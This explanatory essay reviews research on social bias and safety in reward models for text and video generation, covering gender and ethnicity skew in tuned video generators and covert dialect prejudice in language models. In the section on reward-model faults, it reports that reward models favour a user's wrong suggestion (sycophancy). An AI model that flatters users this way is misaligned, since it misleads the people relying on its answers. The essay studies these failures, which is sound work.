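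The model with the highest safety score in the table had trained on its own rollouts without a judge and ended up producing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which contain nothing harmful. This casts some doubt on the from-scratch safety scores too. The ordinary from-scratch model scored higher on safety than the original model despite training on especially unsafe text, probably because much of its writing was too poor to be harmful. The continued-pretraining result doesn't have this problem, since safety and quality rose together.

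OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B graded the finished models, so they weren't scored by the same model that judged them during training. But both judges were given the same prompt, which was to decide whether a text is safe, with no definition of "safe". The scores therefore depend on how the two models apply that word rather than on a written policy.

### What the safety tests leave out

The five tests cover toxic continuations, risky requests and harmless requests that sound risky.

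| Test | Before | After continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe web text held back from training | 68.0 | 93.4 |
| *RealToxicityPrompts* | 88.1 | 96.0 |
| ToxiGen, statements about minority groups | 80.1 | 93.1 |
| XSTest, harmless requests | 85.2 | 88.4 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 39.5 | 49.0 |

The model still gave an unsafe response to about half of the unsafe requests. This is less alarming than it looks, because the model had not been through post-training, which normally teaches refusals.

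None of the five tests measures social bias. ToxiGen comes closest because it checks for hostility towards particular groups, but it doesn't compare how a model treats similar people from different groups. A model could write "she is a nurse" and "he is a doctor" after every ambiguous opening and still get full marks on all five tests. The training judge would also pass both sentences, since each is harmless by itself. Rewards that score one output at a time therefore miss bias that only appears across many outputs, just as filters that check one item at a time do.

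The models were also tested right after this training. Later training can undo such gains, as it did in *Safety Pretraining*, so a developer would want to repeat the tests after post-training.

### Why video is harder to correct

A text model can decline a harmful request and explain why, but a video generator has to produce a video, so it isn't obvious what the better response to a request for gore would be.

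*SAFESORA* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the first human preference data on generated video. Workers compared pairs of videos made from the same prompt and chose the more helpful one and the less harmful one separately. The dataset has 51,691 comparisons and covers 12 categories of harm, including racial and other discrimination. For prompts that could lead to harmful videos, the choices on helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in 53% of comparisons.

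The team trained a separate model to predict each kind of choice, then used both to select a video generator's best outputs for further training. The generator's videos became clearly more helpful, but their harmlessness changed only slightly. The combined score rewarded two conflicting goals, and the generator had no way to refuse a prompt. When the open generators of the time produced harmless videos from harmful prompts, it was mostly because they had failed to follow the prompts. Generators have improved greatly since then, which removes that accidental protection.

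### How a rater's taste becomes a reward

In the usual formula for training a reward model, if it gives two outputs the scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

exp(*r*₁) ÷ (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂))

Suppose raters see pairs of equally good pictures of engineers, one of a man and one of a woman, and choose the man 60% of the time. The scores that best fit these choices are higher for pictures of men by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. This can happen even if no rater states a preference for men or is aware of having one.

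This small bonus can have a large effect in training. The standard method uses a penalty of strength β to keep the model close to where it started. The best policy under that penalty multiplies the odds between two outputs by exp(score gap ÷ β). With β at 0.2, a bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds by about 7.6. A generator that began by drawing equal numbers of men and women would then draw men 88% of the time, a much stronger skew than the raters' own.

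Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, looked for this effect in real video generators. Their test, VideoBiasEval, uses 42 verbs that earlier work had linked to stereotypes, such as baking, fishing, praying and driving. Each verb appears in one prompt about "a person" and in seven that each name an ethnic group (White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern or Latino). None of the prompts mentions gender. The team made ten videos per prompt with each model, and three vision-language models labelled the person's apparent gender and ethnicity in 16 frames of each video.

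The gender score is (men − women) ÷ (men + women), so 0 means equal numbers and 0.5 means three men for every woman. The figures below convert these scores to percentages. On a sample of 400 videos, the automatic labels agreed well with people's judgments on gender (a correlation of 0.89) and less well on ethnicity (0.73).

### The skew before any reward

The video generators were skewed towards men before anyone tuned them with rewards. Men made up about 74% of the people in ModelScope's videos and 88% in VideoCrafter-2's. Cai and colleagues compared these with clips of the same activities from the WebVid-10M video collection, which skewed the other way, with men making up about 44% of the people.

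Cai and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from the image generators on which developers built these video models. This is plausible, because much of what the video models learned comes from images. The mismatch between captions and prompts may also contribute, as it did in Stable Diffusion, since "a person is fishing" may draw on different clips from "a woman is fishing". Either way, anyone who audited only the video clips would have predicted the wrong result.

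Ethnicity in the generated videos followed the clips more closely, but white people's share was much larger. They made up about 39% of the people in the clips whose ethnicity could be identified. For prompts about "a person", they made up about 97% of the people in ModelScope's videos and 89% in VideoCrafter-2's.

### From preference data to reward models

Next, the team examined two large sets of human choices between images, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. They checked which image people had chosen when one showed a man and the other a woman doing the same thing. People favoured images of men for 18 of 26 verbs in HPDv2, and images of women for 11 of 18 verbs in Pick-a-Pic.

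The second result is weak, because if people had no preference, chance alone would produce a lean towards women at least that strong about one time in four. For HPDv2, the corresponding chance is about one in 26.

White people accounted for 43% of the ethnicity labels in HPDv2 and 40% in Pick-a-Pic, while Southeast Asians accounted for 1.4% and 0.2%. Cai and colleagues treat this as a preference for White people, but the image generators may simply have drawn White people more often. These shares are evidence of a preference only if White people were less common among the rejected images.

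To test reward models trained on such data, the team generated 100 images for each combination of verb, ethnicity and gender. A reward model then scored the images against prompts that didn't mention gender. For example, it scored images of East Asian men and East Asian women baking against "An East Asian person is baking", which fits both equally well. The gap between the men's and women's scores is measured in units of the spread of scores, and is positive when men scored higher.

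All three reward models started from CLIP, which had a gap of −0.07. HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2, had a gap of +0.60, so a moderate lean in the human choices had become a strong and consistent preference for men. PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic, had a gap of −0.12, and HPSv2.1, whose training data are private, had one of −0.10. By the paper's statistics, neither average gap differs reliably from CLIP's.

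The supposed preference for White people was weaker in HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 than in CLIP, and PickScore showed no reliable change. Cai and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit and amplify the social biases in human choices, but their figures support this only for gender, and only in one of the three reward models.

### What happened to the videos

The team then tuned the same video generator, a faster version of VideoCrafter-2, separately with each reward model. "Steady" in the table means the label stayed the same in every sampled frame of a video.

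| Reward model | Its lean towards men | Men in videos | White people in videos | Steady gender | Steady ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% | 88.5% | 56.7% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% | 87% | 98.3% | 70.5% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% | 94.4% | 83.3% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% | 94.1% | 75.6% |

The HPSv2.0 reward model made a video generator that already produced mostly men even more skewed towards them. The other two reward models greatly reduced the skew, although they preferred women only very slightly. Each change went in the direction of the reward model's bias but wasn't proportional to it, so a developer can't use a reward model's average score on still images to predict how much it will change the videos.

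White people's share seems to have hardly changed after tuning with HPSv2.0 or HPSv2.1, although the published ethnicity scores make them look much less dominant. The difference seems to come from a shifting baseline. The paper scores a group by how far its share exceeds an even split. With seven groups, an even split would be 14.3%, so no group could score below −0.143, yet Middle Eastern people scored −0.367 after tuning with HPSv2.0. The scores add up only if the even split covers just the groups that appeared, which fell from four to two, and the table assumes this. The few Black and East Asian people in the original videos disappeared with both HPS models.

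All three rewards made people's appearance more consistent within each video. With HPSv2.0, 98.3% of videos kept one gender label throughout, up from 88.5%. This is an improvement, since a person's face shouldn't change halfway through a video, though some of the gain may come from sharper faces that are easier to label. Cai and colleagues worry that consistency also makes stereotypes look more natural, because viewers notice a face that keeps changing but not that nearly every person in a set of smooth videos is a man.

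Generators that other developers had already tuned showed smaller changes. The share of men was 74% for ModelScope and 76% for InstructVideo, the version tuned with HPSv2.0, a difference that could be chance. It was 88% for VideoCrafter-2 and 92% for T2V-Turbo, the version tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other models. The share of men fell when the team used HPSv2.1 alone, so the other two models or the training procedure must have mattered.

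### Rewards built to counter a bias

A reward can push a generator towards showing men, but a developer can also build one that pushes it towards showing women. Cai and colleagues made 2.94 million pairs of images that matched in action and ethnicity but differed in gender. They trained one reward model on labels that always favoured the woman and another on labels that always favoured the man, adding some ordinary preference pairs to each.

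The reward model that favoured women reduced the share of men in the videos from 90% to 65%, while the one that favoured men raised it to 98%. The reduction was uneven across groups, leaving 55% men among East Asian people and about 70% among Black people.

They chose not to train a neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the generator's existing skew. Under the standard formula, a neutral reward would leave the skew unchanged, which is still a reason to want a reward that counteracts it. But HPSv2.1, which was close to neutral, reduced the share of men to 61%, further than the purpose-built reward did, which weakens their argument. A neutral reward model would have been a useful comparison.

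A fixed bonus for women also can't suit every activity. Suppose men outnumber women nine to one in videos of rowing and three to two in videos of reading. A bonus strong enough to balance rowing has to multiply the odds in women's favour by nine, which would produce six women for every man in videos of reading. In the experiment, the reward that favoured women particularly shifted videos of baking, sleeping and sweeping. The overall share of women could therefore be near 50% even if the videos of sweeping mostly showed women and the videos of rowing mostly showed men.

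One way around this would be to score a batch of videos together, giving a smaller reward for each additional man once half of the rowers are men. The paper doesn't test such a reward. It suggests mixing the two kinds of preference data in the proportions that minimize the overall skew, and asking the communities concerned what a fair representation would be.

### Whose opinions language rewards favour

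Reward models for text score some opinions higher than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models, mostly in 2024. Each model scored every possible answer to questions from US opinion surveys, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. Elle then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely these percentages matched the answers of 60 demographic groups.

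The overall match depended mainly on the model. On a second set of questions, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.93. But the ranking of groups from best to worst matched was largely similar across models (average rank correlation of 0.67). The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and poorly matched some religious groups and people with strong political views.

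This doesn't necessarily mean that the reward models score Southern opinions higher. A model that scores all answers about equally gives each a similar percentage, which will resemble the answers of any group whose members disagree. People with strong political views tend to answer alike, so such a model would match them badly whichever answers it scored slightly higher.

The evidence on stereotypes is more direct. In one test, reward models score a stereotyped sentence, its opposite and an irrelevant one. For example, after "He is an Arab from the Middle East", the choices include a claim that he is probably a terrorist and a claim that he is a pacifist. Two of the seven models, Ultra RM and LLMBlender, tended to give the stereotype the highest reward. Several others showed little preference among the three sentences, including the irrelevant one about a dog, so their lack of preference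 may reflect poor comprehension of the text rather than a lack of bias.

Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group barely changed its opinions. With such instructions, two models became more likely to reward stereotypes and one became less likely. Elle didn't train language models with these rewards, so it is unknown how far such models would pick up the same preferences.

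### Why some reward biases resist repair

Newer reward models score better on standard tests but still have systematic faults. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five reward models, including the one then leading a major ranking. It didn't test social bias, but its results suggest how hard social bias might be to fix.

Older reward models are known to give long answers higher scores. When developers trained newer models to avoid this, some of the models overcorrected and scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. Developers who add examples favouring women to remove a bias towards men could cause a similar overcorrection.

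The team also tried a repair that needs no retraining. They find a direction **p** in the model's internal activity that separates, say, long answers from short ones, then remove that component from each activity vector **h**:

**h**′ = **h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

Removing the directions for length, confident wording and answer order from the reward models reduced these biases and lowered average accuracy on a standard test by less than a point. The method failed for sycophancy. Even on questions the reward models could answer, they preferred a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, and removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to favour agreement with users who were right.

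Fein and colleagues expect fairness, like sycophancy, to be one of the harder cases. A reward model sometimes needs information about a person's gender, for instance to judge whether a story uses the right pronouns, so erasing that information would make the model worse.

### The dialect prejudice that human feedback leaves in place

People can avoid saying anything racist and still think less of someone because of how that person speaks. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested language models for this kind of covert prejudice, using a method described in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026). The researchers show a model a tweet in African American English or a version with the same meaning in standard English, neither of which mentions race, and measure how likely the model is to describe the writer with various adjectives.

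Most of the models linked African American English to worse adjectives than Americans had used for African Americans in any survey since the 1930s. The same models described African Americans much more favourably when the prompt named the group. Larger models were no less prejudiced against the dialect. Training on human feedback improved what the models said about African Americans but not how they judged the dialect, so the gap between the two widened.

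One would expect this from rewards that score single answers. Raters mark down an insult about Black people, so the model learns to avoid such insults, but they have no reason to object to an answer that says the writer of a tweet seems "careless". The prejudice shows only when someone compares the model's answers to two versions of the same tweet, and ordinary preference data don't contain such pairs.

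Reward models can themselves be biased against a dialect. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a study in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on average with African American Language and often preferred text in standard English. The paper also describes the gap between open and covert prejudice as largest in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models differ from earlier ones in other ways too, so the comparison can't show that feedback alone widened the gap.

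Recent retests find the same covert prejudice. Abdullah and Orji tested ten open-weight models on 260 sentences in four varieties: standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The prompts asked about the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate. For each adjective they calculated

*q* = score after the dialect − score after standard American English

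where the score is the logarithm of the adjective's probability, adjusted for length. For a one-token adjective such as "messy", a *q* of 0.5 would mean that the dialect makes the word about 65% more likely.

All ten models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Pidgin's were the most negative. Nigerian Standard English was linked to more favourable adjectives than American English for tenants, but to less favourable ones as the relationship became closer. Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English are both Nigerian, so the difference between them suggests that models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to its speakers' identity. The Nigerian sentences may exaggerate some features because a language model wrote them, although two native speakers checked them. The test also measures word choice, not decisions about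 real tenants.

Open prejudice also remains in some models. In *Aligning to What?* (2025), every model tested associated African Americans with unfavourable traits, even when the prompt named the group.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models show more bias when they rate tweets in matched pairs than when they rate them singly. "Amplifies" refers to this difference, not to an increase over the bias in the training data. Judge models often compare two answers, as Meta's did for quality, so this effect could bias the rewards.

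### Does the bias only move to the judge?

One could argue that rewards only move bias from the data to the judge. HPSv2.0 is the best example, since it learned a preference from human raters and transferred it to a video generator. Judges also learn from web data, since the three video reward models started from CLIP and Meta's judge started from Llama. A stereotype in the raw data can therefore return through the reward, and repeated preference training could then strengthen it, as happened with some planted traits.

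A biased judge can still identify threats, so its rewards can help reduce harmful content. After training, the share of unsafe continuations on Meta's unsafe web text fell from 32% to about 7%, according to a grader that was not used in the training. The judge's errors still matter in borderline cases, where a simple instruction to mark text as safe or unsafe could penalise slang or frank writing about sex.

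The argument is too optimistic about social bias, because the original bias often remains and a biased judge then adds to it. Under every reward tested, close to nine in ten people in the videos were still white, and models trained on human feedback still showed dialect prejudice.

One advantage of moving a bias to the judge is that a judge is much easier to examine and replace than billions of web pages. Cai and colleagues could measure a reward model's preference for men with a set of matched images, and the share of men in the videos ranged from 61% to 98% depending on the reward. But the near-neutral scores of HPSv2.1 and PickScore did not predict how strongly these reward models would change the videos. A developer therefore also has to test the finished model, using prompts or texts that differ only in the group they suggest.
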